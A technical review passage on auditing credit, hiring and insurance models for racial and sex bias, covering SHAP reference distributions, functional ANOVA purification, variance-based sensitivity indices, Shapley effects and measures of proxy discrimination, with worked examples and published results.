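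Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both approaches on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional SHAP values, and then set up to ten of them to the population average, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional one. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal SHAP value of a feature is exactly how much the model's output changes when you set that feature to its average. The experiment shows which values are more useful to an applicant who wants to change the model's output, but not which are better evidence of bias.

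The best argument for being faithful to the data is that marginal sampling creates unrealistic people. Developers train a model on real combinations of features, and its scores for other combinations may be arbitrary. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) simulates a task in which this causes errors. Each record had 20 features that were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of records, the first five features followed the opposite value, and a model learned to flag these outliers. A correct explanation should therefore give those five features the five largest SHAP values. Marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more, while conditional values failed far less often. Mixing two ordinary records can create an outlier, so the marginal values partly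 reflected how the model scored artificial outliers. An auditor could easily have the same problem with a fraud-detection model, which looks for unusual combinations.

Marginal values can also differ between models that make the same prediction for almost everyone. Frye and colleagues report two models of census income that agreed on 98.5% of people but had different marginal SHAP values for sex and similar conditional ones. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the more serious problem that a model can rely entirely on race for realistic people even though race has a marginal SHAP value of zero. When an audit relies on predictions for people who do not exist, a developer can change its results without changing how the model treats real people.

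Conditional values can also be calculated for attributes that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index (BMI). When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, it received substantial conditional SHAP values because it correlates with the model's inputs. They suggest that the method could reveal implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that the developer excluded. But adding BMI also reduced the importance of the other features, even though the model had not changed. A conditional SHAP value therefore depends on which features the auditor lists, and a long list of proxies will reduce the share attributed to race.

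This dilution is a good reason not to use conditional SHAP values as the main measure of either direct use or a group gap. In the example with f = x₁ and an exact copy, suppose x₁ is the sensitive attribute. Flipping x₁ moves the output by 1, and the group gap is also 1. But the conditional SHAP value of x₁ differs between the groups by only ½, because the copy receives the other half. To measure the gap, the auditor can compare the two groups' average scores, which is faithful to the data and doesn't require sampling artificial people. Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can identify proxies.

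For detecting direct use, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, provided that the auditor checks the artificial applicants. If changing only the stated sex of a 30-year-old applicant changes the score, that is good evidence of direct use. For an implausible applicant, such as a 20-year-old pensioner, the result is weak evidence either way. The auditor can restrict the calculation to people whose other features are common in both groups. If there are hardly any such people, the data cannot separate the attribute from its proxies, and neither conditional sampling nor the generalized decomposition can fix that.

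### How purification moves effects onto a sensitive attribute

The reference distribution also matters when an auditor receives a model as tables of effects and never draws a sample. The purification algorithm from Lengerich and colleagues moves averages out of interaction tables and into main effects without changing any prediction. The weights used to compute these averages are a reference distribution.

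For f = AZ, start with everything in the interaction table and nothing in the main effects:

| | Z = +1 | Z = −1 | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% with Z = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| A = −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.6 |

With equal weights, every row and column already averages zero, so the algorithm moves nothing and A has no main effect. With 80% of the weight on Z = +1, it takes 0.6 out of the top row and −0.6 out of the bottom row. These amounts become the main effect of A, and the interaction table keeps what is left:

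| | Z = +1 | Z = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = +1 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| A = −1 | −0.4 | +1.6 |

An applicant with A = +1 and Z = +1 still scores 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

If the weights instead give two evenly split features a correlation of 0.6, both rows average +0.6. The constant is then +0.6 and race has no main effect, as in the generalized decomposition of the same model.

Lengerich and colleagues try three sets of weights. Uniform weights count every cell of a table equally, and empirical weights count the people in each cell of the training data. What they call Laplace weights add these two together so that no cell has a weight of zero. Uniform weights depend on how the model divides its features. If a tree-based model splits age at 20, 22, 24 and 60, three of the five age bands cover people under 24, and uniform weights give those bands 60% of the total. If retraining changed the splits, uniform weights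 would represent a different population.

The researchers applied the method to COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and helps guide bail decisions in the United States. They trained additive models with interactions to imitate its risk scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The strength of the main effects varied significantly with the weights, so two auditors who chose different weights could disagree about how much an attribute matters even if they used the same model and algorithm.

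How much the weights matter depends on how the model divides its effects between main effects and interactions. In models of deaths in intensive care, changing the weights barely moved the curve for age when the training method fitted main effects before interactions, but moved it noticeably for boosted trees that learned both together. The curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure involved in many interactions, was sensitive to the weights even when main effects were fitted first.

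Lengerich and colleagues conclude that a model should be interpreted using the true distribution of the data. This is sensible if the auditor wants to describe the model's average behaviour in a particular population. However, the resulting main effect can change even when the model stays the same, because the true distribution changes whenever the lender enters a new market or attracts different applicants.

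### Comparing groups with one reference

Drawing separate curves for men and women can reveal interactions that a combined curve hides. But if each group's own data is used as its reference, which seems fair, functional ANOVA can show a difference in treatment where only the people differ, as Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) show in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*.

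Economists have long used linear models to split a gap between two populations, such as a pay gap, into a part due to the populations' features and a part due to how outcomes depend on those features. Functional ANOVA looks like a natural way to extend this method to more complex models.

In their simplest example, the model is f = x₁ + x₂ for both populations, and the two features are independent. Both features average zero in population H. In population K, x₁ averages μ and x₂ averages zero. Decomposing the model separately on each population gives:

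| Component | Using H as the reference | Using K as the reference | Difference, K minus H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | μ | +μ |
| Main effect of x₁ | x₁ | x₁ − μ | −μ |
| Main effect of x₂ | x₂ | x₂ | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose x₁ is the points for credit history and μ is 10. The model adds the same points for the same history in both groups, and the whole ten-point gap exists because K's members have longer histories. An auditor who reads the table row by row would conclude that the model starts K's members ten points higher and then deducts ten points from them for credit history. These two false differences cancel in the total, but an auditor who looks only at the main effect of x₁ will not see this.

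The same thing happens with the model f = 5Z when race and address have a correlation of 0.6. Decomposing the model on the group with A = +1 gives a constant of 3 and an address effect of 5Z − 3, while decomposing it on the other group gives a constant of −3 and an address effect of 5Z + 3. Two neighbours with Z = +1, one from each group, both score 5, but an auditor would explain the first score as 3 + 2 and the second as −3 + 8. Because the constants differ by six, the model appears to give one group a six-point advantage, although it has no race input.

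In these examples the curves differ only in height, so an auditor who compares slopes would not be misled. But slopes can mislead when the model includes interactions. If f = x₁x₂ and the features are independent, the slope of the curve for x₁ is the average of x₂, so two groups with different averages of x₂ have curves with different slopes even though the model applies the same formula to both. Quintero and colleagues use this function to show that accumulated local effects, a method that adds up average changes over small steps, has the same problem.

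The error is hard to avoid, because a component causes none only if the version computed on K also averages zero among the people in H. For additive models with independent features, this means every feature must have the same average contribution in both populations. Ruling out the error for every possible model requires the two populations to have identical distributions, in which case there is little to compare.

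For features with countably many values, Quintero and colleagues prove that a decomposition avoids the error for every pair of populations only if it does not depend on the population. They conjecture that the same holds for continuous features. Using a uniform reference distribution for both groups is one solution, but it may require scoring people whose combinations of features make no sense. They do not resolve this conflict, and they acknowledge that their condition may be stricter than most applications need.

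An audit usually needs only a valid comparison of two particular groups, so the auditor can pool them and use the combined population as the reference for both. In the credit-history example with groups of equal size, the constant is 5 and the main effect of x₁ is x₁ − 5 for everyone. That effect averages +5 in K and −5 in H, which correctly assigns the ten-point gap to credit history. If one group is much larger, it will dominate the pooled reference, so it is worth repeating the calculation with equal weight on each group.

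### Choosing, documenting and varying the reference

The audit question should determine the reference:

| Question | Reference |
|---|---|
| Does the model use the attribute directly? | The other features of real people, taken together, after removing people for whom the changed attribute is implausible |
| How far apart are the groups' average scores? | Each group's own members |
| Which features account for the gap? | One pooled population for both groups |
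| Why did this applicant get a low score? | A stated baseline, such as applicants who only just passed |

The reference distribution should represent the people to whom the lender or employer applies the model. Approved borrowers are a poor choice for an audit of refusals because the model helped select them.

It is best to choose the reference before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who wants to show that f = AZ ignores race can look for a population with equal numbers at each address. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey reasonably treat the result's dependence on the reference as a fault only if researchers do not state their baseline or if they present the result as canonical. For tabular data, they recommend marginal SHAP values by default, with a discussion of conditional values when the correlation between features is structural. They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist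 for attribution studies.

A bias audit should document at least who is in the reference data, the dates the data cover, the sampling method and any weights. It should also document how the auditor handled unrealistic combinations of feature values, and the software version. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's tool for tree models changed from conditional to marginal averages, so the same command may have computed different quantities in different versions.

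The size of the reference sample matters too. If the true main effect of A in f = AZ is zero, a random sample of 100 people typically gives a coefficient about 0.1 from zero, because the sample won't contain exactly equal numbers at each address. With 512 people, the number Fumagalli and colleagues used for their marginal decomposition, the typical error is about 0.04. Drawing several samples reveals this error, which is separate from any instability due to retraining the model.

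The auditor should then repeat the analysis with other defensible reference distributions, such as last year's applicants, everyone eligible to apply, or a population with equal numbers from each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) provides a precedent by running its audit method with both marginal and conditional SHAP values on four prediction tasks from US census data.

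For an attribute A with two values, flip tests show in advance how much the weights on a given set of people could matter. Each test subtracts a person's score with A = −1 from their score with A = +1. If the reference distribution reweights these people but keeps each person's other features together, the difference between the main effect's two values is a weighted average of the flip results, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest. Drawing the features independently can give a difference outside that range, because it creates combinations that none of these people have. If the flip results range from 1 to 5 points, reweighting the same people cannot make the difference zero or negative. If they range from −2 to 2 points, the auditor should report the effects separately for people whose scores rise and people whose scores fall, because a single main effect would mostly reflect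 how many of each the reference contains.

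## Finding dependence through proxies and tracing it to features

A model that never receives race as an input has no main effect of race, even if its outcomes differ widely between racial groups. The conditional main effect does reflect a gap, such as the six points for f = 5Z at r = 0.6, but only restates that gap. An auditor who knows applicants' race from another source can also examine how much of the variation in scores is associated with race, which features carry that association, and whether the model is in effect inferring race from them.

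### Four indices for correlated features

For independent features, a first-order index and a total index describe an attribute's share of the variance. Bénesse and colleagues use four indices when features are correlated, adapting a method from sensitivity analysis. They differ in what they count:

| Index | Influence through correlated features | Joint effects |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Counted | Not counted |
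| Total | Counted | Counted |
| Independent first-order | Not counted | Not counted |
| Independent total | Not counted | Counted |

Suppose the auditor redraws an applicant's race at random. For the ordinary indices, the applicant's address changes as well, to match where members of the new group live. For the independent indices, the address stays the same, and the auditor draws the new race from the people who live there. Two of the four indices require only simple averages:

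first-order index of A = variance of the average score given A / V

independent total index of A = average variance of the score given all other features / V

Bénesse and colleagues tried the indices on three simulations with a sensitive attribute S and one other feature X, both normally distributed with a variance of 1. None of the formulas contains an interaction, so the first-order and total versions are equal. The exact values for S are:

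| Model | Correlation of S and X | Ordinary indices of S | Independent indices of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The model 2X doesn't contain S, but a quarter of its variance is still associated with S. The other two rows have the same formula, so changing S alone moves the output by the same amount in both. Correlation raises the ordinary indices from 0.16 to 0.53 and lowers the independent indices from 0.16 to 0.09. The simulated estimates for S came within 0.03 of these values. Bénesse and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for their estimators, so an auditor can compute confidence intervals for the estimates.

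A first-order index of zero means only that the groups have equal averages. Suppose every woman scores 50, while half of the men score 0 and half score 100. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 60 would reject every woman and accept half of the men. The Cramér–von Mises index avoids this problem by averaging the first-order indices of the yes-or-no decisions produced by every possible cut-off, with more weight on cut-offs that split the population evenly. Bénesse and colleagues add an independent version, which extends the independent total index in the same way.

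They computed both versions for a gradient-boosted classifier on the Adult income data. The two differed most for age, which they attribute to its correlation with most other features, such as education and marital status. The difference was also clear for sex, so they conclude that sex acts through other features and that removing it is not enough to make the predictor fair. Race had a lower index than sex, which agrees with earlier estimates of the impact ratio of 0.34 to 0.37 for sex and 0.54 to 0.63 for ethnic origin.

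### The index for disparate treatment

In a table, Bénesse and colleagues match common definitions of fairness with indices. They correctly pair equal average outcomes with the first-order index. For avoiding disparate treatment, they give the average variance of the output given X and label it the total index. X must mean the non-sensitive features, because the output has no variance when every input is fixed. But they define the *independent* total index using the average variance given those features, so the label looks like a mistake.

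The simulation with 2X supports this reading. The model treats people with different values of S identically, yet its total index for S is 0.25, while its independent total index is zero. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, also read Bénesse and colleagues as proposing the independent total index for direct discrimination.

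The ordinary total index can also miss direct use. Take −3A + 5Z with normally distributed features, each with a variance of 1, and r = 0.6. We can write Z as 0.6A + 0.8R, where R is noise that is independent of A and also has a variance of 1. Then

−3A + 5Z = −3A + 3A + 4R = 4R

The model subtracts three points for each unit of A, but the first-order and total indices of A are both zero because the direct path and the path through Z cancel. The independent total index is 0.36. These values contradict Bénesse and colleagues' statements that a total index of zero rules out every causal path from the attribute to the outcome, and that the total index is never smaller than the independent one.

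With categorical features, the total index also depends on an assumption we can't test with the data. In the small model with r = 0.6, we could give 60% of applicants the address that matches their race and the rest a random one, or give 80% the matching address and 20% the opposite one. Both processes produce the same population, but the total index of A for f = 5Z is 0.6 under the first and 1 under the second. The first-order index and the independent total index don't need this assumption, so they are better choices for race and sex.

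### How a good proxy shrinks the index

For the small model f = aA + bZ + cAZ, the independent total index holds Z at its observed values and lets A vary. At a fixed Z, the model is

f = bZ + (a + cZ)A

The first term is now a constant. Among people with that Z, A has an average of rZ, so its variance is 1 − r² and the variance of the score is (a + cZ)²(1 − r²). When we average over the two values of Z, the term 2acZ disappears, leaving

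independent total index of A = (a² + c²)(1 − r²) / V

The part a² + c² comes from the flip test, as it does with independent features. The factor 1 − r² comes from the population. It shrinks as the proxy improves because fewer people at each address belong to the other group. For the model 5A, flipping race always changes the score by ten points, but the index falls as the city becomes more segregated:

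| Correlation r | Independent total index of A | Change in score from flipping A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 points |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 10 points |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 10 points |

A developer could exploit this. If race is the only input to the model 5A, race's index is 1. When r = 0.9, adding address as a second input with no weight lowers that index to 0.19 without changing anyone's score.

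For any model and any attribute with two values, the numerator is the average over applicants of

p(1 − p) × (change in score from flipping A)²

where p is the probability that someone with the applicant's other features has A = +1. If those features reveal race almost perfectly, p is close to 0 or 1 and even a large change hardly counts. This is another reason to report the changes themselves alongside the index.

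The four models from the earlier comparison, again with r = 0.6, show what the two indices can and can't separate:

| Model | First-order index of A | Independent total index of A |
|---|---|---|
| 5A | 1 | 0.64 |
| 5Z | 0.36 | 0 |
| −3A + 5Z | 0 | 0.36 |
| AZ | 0 | 1 |

The indices correctly distinguish 5Z, which has a gap but doesn't use A directly, from −3A + 5Z, which uses A directly but has no gap. But the difference between the indices doesn't measure influence through proxies. For 5A, the difference is 0.36 even though the model ignores address.

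The same caution applies to the Adult results. Other features help predict sex, so part of the difference between the two indices may be shrinkage. When Hiabu and colleagues retrained the model without the sex feature, about half of the difference between men and women remained, which is stronger evidence that proxies matter in these data.

Shrinkage also affects Bénesse and colleagues' results for COMPAS, which come from records of 7,214 defendants. Every feature had an independent index of zero, including age and the number of earlier crimes. They infer that the algorithm doesn't rely on any single variable and makes virtually no use of gender or ethnicity. But a feature can also have an index close to zero because the other features predict it well, so this result can't show that COMPAS ignores race. When they analysed the algorithm's prediction errors instead of its scores, race did have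 an influence.

### Shapley effects

*Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* argues for combining the different kinds of influence into one number per feature. The value of a set of features is the variance of the average score given those features. A feature's Shapley effect is the value it adds, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added, as in SHAP.

The argument for this measure rests on four conditions:

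- The effects of all features add up to the variance of the output.
- Two features that always contribute equally get equal effects.
- A feature that never adds any value gets zero.
- If the value is a sum of two parts, so is each effect.

Only Shapley's rule satisfies all four. Its effects are also never negative, unlike the shares in the generalized decomposition, and it requires no strong assumptions about how the features are distributed.

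The trouble is that a feature can add value without the model using it. The small model has only two orders. If A comes first, it adds the variance of the groups' average scores, and if it comes second, it adds whatever variance remains once Z is known. Divided by V, the result is

Shapley effect of A = ½ (first-order index + independent total index)

For f = Z this is r²/2, which approaches one half as the proxy becomes perfect. The third condition doesn't help, because knowing A improves a guess of the score when Z is unknown. At r = 0.6, the Shapley effect of race is 0.18 for both 5Z and −3A + 5Z. An auditor who saw only this number couldn't tell a lender that never uses race from one that deducts points for it. A Shapley effect of zero is more useful, since both indices in the formula must then be zero. Reporting the two indices separately is better than averaging them.

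The extension to groups of features also needs care. The paper's example is a decision with three independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no. If X₁ is yes, the decision equals X₂, and otherwise it equals X₃. As shares of the variance, the Shapley effects are 25% for X₁ and 37.5% for each of the others. (The paper prints half the correct value for X₁.) The Shapley effect improves on the first-order index, which is zero for X₁.

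But the Shapley-Owen effect of the pair X₂ and X₃ is also zero, and the paper concludes that the decision is "completely unbiased" with respect to them. Suppose X₁ is the type of loan, X₂ is sex and X₃ is ethnicity. The decision depends only on sex for one type of loan and only on ethnicity for the other. Together, sex and ethnicity explain half of the variance in decisions even when the type of loan is unknown. The pair's effect is zero because it measures whether the two features reinforce or offset each other, and on average they do neither.

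The number of steps needed to compute these effects exactly grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper's main technical contribution is a way to approximate the model with polynomials, so that much of the calculation can be done once and reused for all models.

### Splitting a group gap by feature

The indices above measure how much the output varies with race or sex, but not which inputs are responsible. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) applies functional ANOVA within each group to calculate how much each input contributes to the gap in yes-or-no decisions between groups.

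Their method starts from a fact about such decisions. If a group's approval rate is p, the variance of its decisions is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by 1 − p gives back the approval rate. The gap between two groups is therefore

variance in group 1 / (1 − p₁) − variance in group 2 / (1 − p₂)

Functional ANOVA splits the variance of the model's decisions within each group into contributions from single features and combinations of features. The "fairness influence function" of a feature is its contribution in the group with the higher approval rate minus its contribution in the other group, after dividing each contribution by 1 − p, where p is that group's approval rate. A feature with a positive value widens the gap in approval rates, and one with a negative value narrows it. The values for all features and combinations add up to the gap.

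In their example, a decision tree uses fitness and income to determine eligibility for health insurance. It does not use age, but both features are related to age. Applicants with a fitness of at least 0.61 need an income of at least 0.29, and everyone else needs an income of at least 0.69. Among 1,000 simulated people in each age group, the tree accepts 69.5% of the young and 16.5% of the elderly, a gap of 53 percentage points. A second version of the tree lowers the income threshold for less fit applicants from 0.69 to 0.55. This helps the elderly, who tend to have higher incomes.

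| | Original tree | Modified tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.355 | 0.322 |
| Income | 0.098 | −0.388 |
| Fitness and income jointly | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Sum of the estimates | 0.508 | 0.004 |
| Actual gap | 0.53 | 0.001 |

The sums don't match the gaps exactly because the influences are estimates. Neither tree has a main effect of age, and the gap alone would suggest that the modified tree's predictions are unrelated to age. Splitting the gap shows two large influences, from income and fitness, that cancel. If the company later sells insurance where the elderly are poorer, income may no longer offset fitness and the gap could return.

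However, an influence function compares how much a feature makes decisions vary *within* each group, so it can attribute the gap between groups to the wrong feature. Suppose a lender approves people who own a home and also win a random draw. Half of each group wins the draw, but 90% of one group and 10% of the other own homes. The approval rates are 45% and 5%, a gap of 0.40, and the groups differ only in home ownership. Yet the formula assigns 0.366 of the gap to the draw, 0.017 to home ownership and 0.017 to their combination.

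This happens because winning the draw matters more in a group where most people own homes. If the groups are equal in size, SHAP values computed with one pooled reference population assign the entire 0.40 gap to home ownership. Ghosh and colleagues criticize SHAP-based splits for approximating the total gap inaccurately and for leaving out joint effects. But even influences that add up to the correct total can identify the wrong cause. Before attributing the gap to the feature with the largest influence, the auditor should check that the feature's distribution differs between the groups.

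### Measuring whether a price depends on guessing the attribute

Even a correct split can't distinguish a feature that predicts claims from one that helps a model guess a policyholder's ethnicity. Lindholm and colleagues designed their measure of proxy discrimination to make this distinction for insurance prices.

Suppose x is a risk factor spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of belonging to group 1 is equal to x. Expected claims are ½ + x in group 0 and 1½ + x in group 1. An insurer that leaves out group membership and predicts claims as accurately as possible will charge

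½ + x + (probability of group 1 given x) = ½ + 2x

The price rises twice as fast with x as claims do within either group. Half of the slope reflects risk, and the other half arises because people with a high x are more likely to be in group 1.

To avoid this, an insurer must combine the groups' expected claims with weights that don't depend on x. Write e₀(x) and e₁(x) for the expected claims of people with features x in each group. Lindholm and colleagues treat a price as free of proxy discrimination if it has the form

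c + v₀e₀(x) + v₁e₁(x)

where c, v₀ and v₁ are the same for everyone, and v₀ and v₁ are not negative and add up to at most 1. They let the weights add up to less than 1 because a flat price, which treats everyone alike, should also pass. The measure is the squared distance from the actual price to the closest price of this form:

proxy discrimination = smallest average of (price − c − v₀e₀ − v₁e₁)² / variance of the price

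The measure runs from 0 to 1 and works for any set of prices, even if the auditor doesn't know how the insurer calculated them. It is 0 exactly when the price has the permitted form. In the example, the closest permitted price is 1 + x, and the measure is ¼. If the insurer instead charges 3x, which gives the same average price, the measure rises to 4/9.

According to *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026), the most accurate price calculated without the attribute involves proxy discrimination only if two conditions hold. The permitted features must carry information about the attribute, and expected claims must differ between groups among people with the same permitted features. If either condition fails, the measure from Lindholm and colleagues is zero for that price.

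The group gap has no such link to claims. Lindholm and colleagues measure it with the first-order index, meaning the share of the price's variance that lies between the groups. This share is ⅓ for ½ + 2x and also ⅓ for 1 + x, although the second price is free of proxy discrimination. (The gap in money does fall by half, from 0.67 to 0.33.)

Two insurers can charge identical prices to identical populations and get opposite results for proxy discrimination. Suppose both add 3Z to a flat premium, where Z is address, and address has a correlation of 0.6 with race, A. The racial groups' average prices differ by 3.6 in both cases. If expected claims also vary by 3Z and race adds no predictive information, proxy discrimination is 0. If expected claims vary by 5A and address predicts them only through its correlation with race, 3Z is still the most accurate adjustment based on address, but proxy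 discrimination is 1.

The measure therefore depends on good outcome data for each group. Insurers can often compare prices with actual claims. In hiring, the outcome might be a manager's rating, and if managers underrate one group, a model that reproduces their bias could still get a low score.

### A motor insurance portfolio

Lindholm and colleagues applied their measures to a motor insurer's records, which cover 165,511 policy years and 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded policyholders' ethnicity but did not use it for pricing, and the researchers replaced the five categories with random codes. Group 1 had 36.5 claims per 100 policy years, compared with 23 to 26 in the other groups.

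They used neural networks to predict claim frequency and compared three prices. The discrimination-free price averages each policyholder's expected claims over all five ethnicities, weighted by each ethnicity's share of the portfolio.

| Price | Share of variance between ethnic groups | Proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.0892 | 0.00924 |
| Leaves out ethnicity | 0.0639 | 0.00277 |
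| Discrimination-free | 0.0533 | 0 |

Leaving out ethnicity reduced the share between groups by 28%, and removing the remaining proxy discrimination reduced it by a further 17%. About 60% of the original share remained because the groups differ in features that predict claims. An insurer could therefore remove all proxy discrimination by this definition and still face a disparate-impact claim.

The value of 0.00277 is small partly because it is a ratio of squared quantities. Its square root is about 0.05, so the typical distance from a permitted price is about 5% of the standard deviation of prices. Lindholm and colleagues judged this to be material after comparing it with deliberate distortions of the model. Proxy discrimination also varied widely between policyholders. It was highest for drivers in group 1 aged about 20, where some prices exceeded the closest permitted price by about 0.06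 claims a year. The average policyholder made 0.25 claims a year.

To find the features responsible, the researchers took the difference between each person's price and the closest permitted price, then analysed the variance of this difference using first-order indices, total indices and Shapley effects. All three require models of how the difference varies with one or more features, because the features are correlated.

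The feature with the largest first-order index was covariate 17, whose real name was withheld for commercial reasons. One of its five levels applied to 17.1% of group 1 but to at most 1.8% of any other group. Given the group sizes, about two-thirds of the people at that level belonged to group 1, which made up only 9% of the portfolio. The largest price differences also occurred at this level. Age contributed only moderately, even though young drivers were the most affected.

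Under the formula that Lindholm and colleagues use, an exact Shapley effect can't be negative, because learning another feature can never reduce the variance that the known features explain. They report negative effects for two features and suggest that these features reduce proxy discrimination, but the negative values must come from the approximations, which combined a neural network with a shortcut for averaging over orders. The size of these values gives a rough idea of how large the errors are, and an auditor should not interpret positive effects of similar size.

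### When guessing the attribute flattens the price

The measure can also be zero when a price depends on guessing the attribute. Lindholm and colleagues vary their example so that people with a high x are *less* likely to belong to group 1. In one case, that probability falls from 0.875 at x = 0 to 0.125 at x = 1. The most accurate price without the attribute is then 1.375 + 0.25x. Its slope is below 1, so it has the permitted form and the measure is zero.

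The discrimination-free price is 1 + x, so someone with x = 0 pays 1.375 instead of 1, purely because people with a low x usually belong to group 1. Lindholm and colleagues mention a stricter definition for prices of this kind, in which c is zero and the weights add up to 1. It would detect the problem, although the ratio can then exceed 1 and is 9 in this case.

Abootalebi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by splitting the slope of the price. They let x vary in two places separately: in the expected claims for each group, and in the probability of belonging to each group. With two groups, the part of the slope due to guessing is

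proxy effect = change in the probability of group 1 per unit of x × (e₁(x) − e₀(x))

In the original example, the slope of 2 is the sum of a direct effect of 1 and a proxy effect of 1. In the reversed example, the slope of 0.25 is the sum of a direct effect of 1 and a proxy effect of −0.75, so separating the two shows that the proxy effect offsets most of the direct effect.

They tested the method on motor policies from a 2015 pricing competition, with gender as the protected attribute and age as the feature of interest. Each additional year of age lowered the odds that a policyholder was female by about 1%, or the probability by at most 0.26 percentage points. Age is therefore a poor proxy for gender in this portfolio, and the proxy effects were weak but systematic.

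The basic method requires smooth models and continuous features. A second dataset had mostly categorical features, so the researchers first converted the categories into continuous coordinates. They then split the price difference between two customer profiles into direct and proxy parts, and again found weak effects related to gender. They chose simple models in both studies, so a more flexible pricing model that combines many features might infer gender more accurately and produce larger proxy effects.

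## Testing attributions against known reliance and across retrained models

An auditor can compute an attribution correctly without knowing whether the method would detect a model's reliance on race. The most direct check is to run the method on models whose reliance on race is already known. A separate check is to retrain the model and see whether the result holds, since a lender who trains the same kind of model twice may get two models that use race differently.

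### Planted signals

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so a model could learn to recognize this group from the tag instead of the bones. The other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

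To test whether a model relied on a signal, they ran a one-way flip test, adding the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the planted class. Models whose predictions switched more than 85% of the time served as examples of reliance, and those whose predictions switched less than 10% of the time served as controls.

The researchers then tested four image attribution methods, a method that scores concepts chosen by the user, and a method that ranks training examples by influence. The image attributions and the concept method could detect a visible signal such as the tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but they did worse with the blur. Image attributions also highlighted signals in control models that did not use them. When the researchers examined only images without the signal, as someone unaware of it would,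 no method could reliably distinguish models that used the signal from models that did not.

In a study with 200 participants, people who did not know about the signal could not detect the models' reliance on it with any of the methods tested. Among those who did know, only the concept method helped, and only for visible signals.

None of these methods computes a main effect, and the comparison of image attributions relied on visual similarity, which has no counterpart for a table of applicants. The numerical results therefore don't apply to credit or hiring models, though auditors can test those models with the same experimental design. An auditor who suspects direct use of race knows which input to examine, so the task is easier than looking for an unknown proxy. The false alarms also show why a test needs control models that ignore the attribute.

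### Comparing attributions with retrained models

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, tested three explanation methods on random forests trained to predict income from the Adult data and from 2023 census data for California and Louisiana. They compared the attributions with the gaps between groups and with forests retrained without sex or race. They did not deliberately make any model rely on a sensitive attribute.

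Besides SHAP, they used LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one person, and DiCE, which searches for a small set of changes that would reverse a decision. For SHAP and LIME, they took the people with a favourable prediction and subtracted the women's average attribution for sex from the men's. For DiCE, they measured how much more often the suggested changes included sex for rejected women than for rejected men.

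| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favourable predictions, men minus women | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
| Same gap after retraining without sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
| LIME difference for sex | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| SHAP difference for sex | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| DiCE difference for sex, percentage points | 43 | 10 | 16 |

Papanikou and colleagues conclude that unequal outcomes come with similar signs of unfairness in the attributions. That is true in all three datasets, but the dataset in which sex matters most depends on the attribution method. LIME ranks the datasets in the same order as the gap in outcomes, while Adult ranks first under DiCE and last under SHAP.

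An attribution for the sex input need not match the whole gap, so the SHAP result for Adult isn't necessarily a failure. Retraining without sex reduced the gap by only 0.013 on Adult, compared with 0.044 in California and 0.127 in Louisiana, and the SHAP differences rank the datasets in the same order. The SHAP values may therefore have reflected use of the sex input itself, while other features accounted for most of the gap on Adult. Three datasets can't establish this, especially since the researchers computed SHAP values for only 50 or 100 people per group in each outcome category. Retraining is also an imperfect measure of direct use, since the SHAP contributions of marital status and relationship rose on Adult after the researchers removed sex.

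Every model in this study had a gap, so the study can't show how often the methods would wrongly flag a fair model. The study also tested the rankings as a whole by replacing features with their averages in order of importance, and the predicted probabilities fell faster than with a random order. This is a weak test, because a ranking can beat a random order and still misplace sex.

How an auditor combines individual attributions also affects the conclusion. On Adult, averaging the absolute LIME values made sex appear about equally important for men and women. Averaging the signed values showed that sex mostly counted against women, so an auditor should report both averages.

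*FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a sharper contrast between attribution and outcome, again on the Adult data. Race has a SHAP importance of only 0.010, while the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions is 0.564. The paper attributes the difference to proxies. That is plausible, but no one planted the dependence, and the tool trains its own neural network instead of examining the one a company uses.

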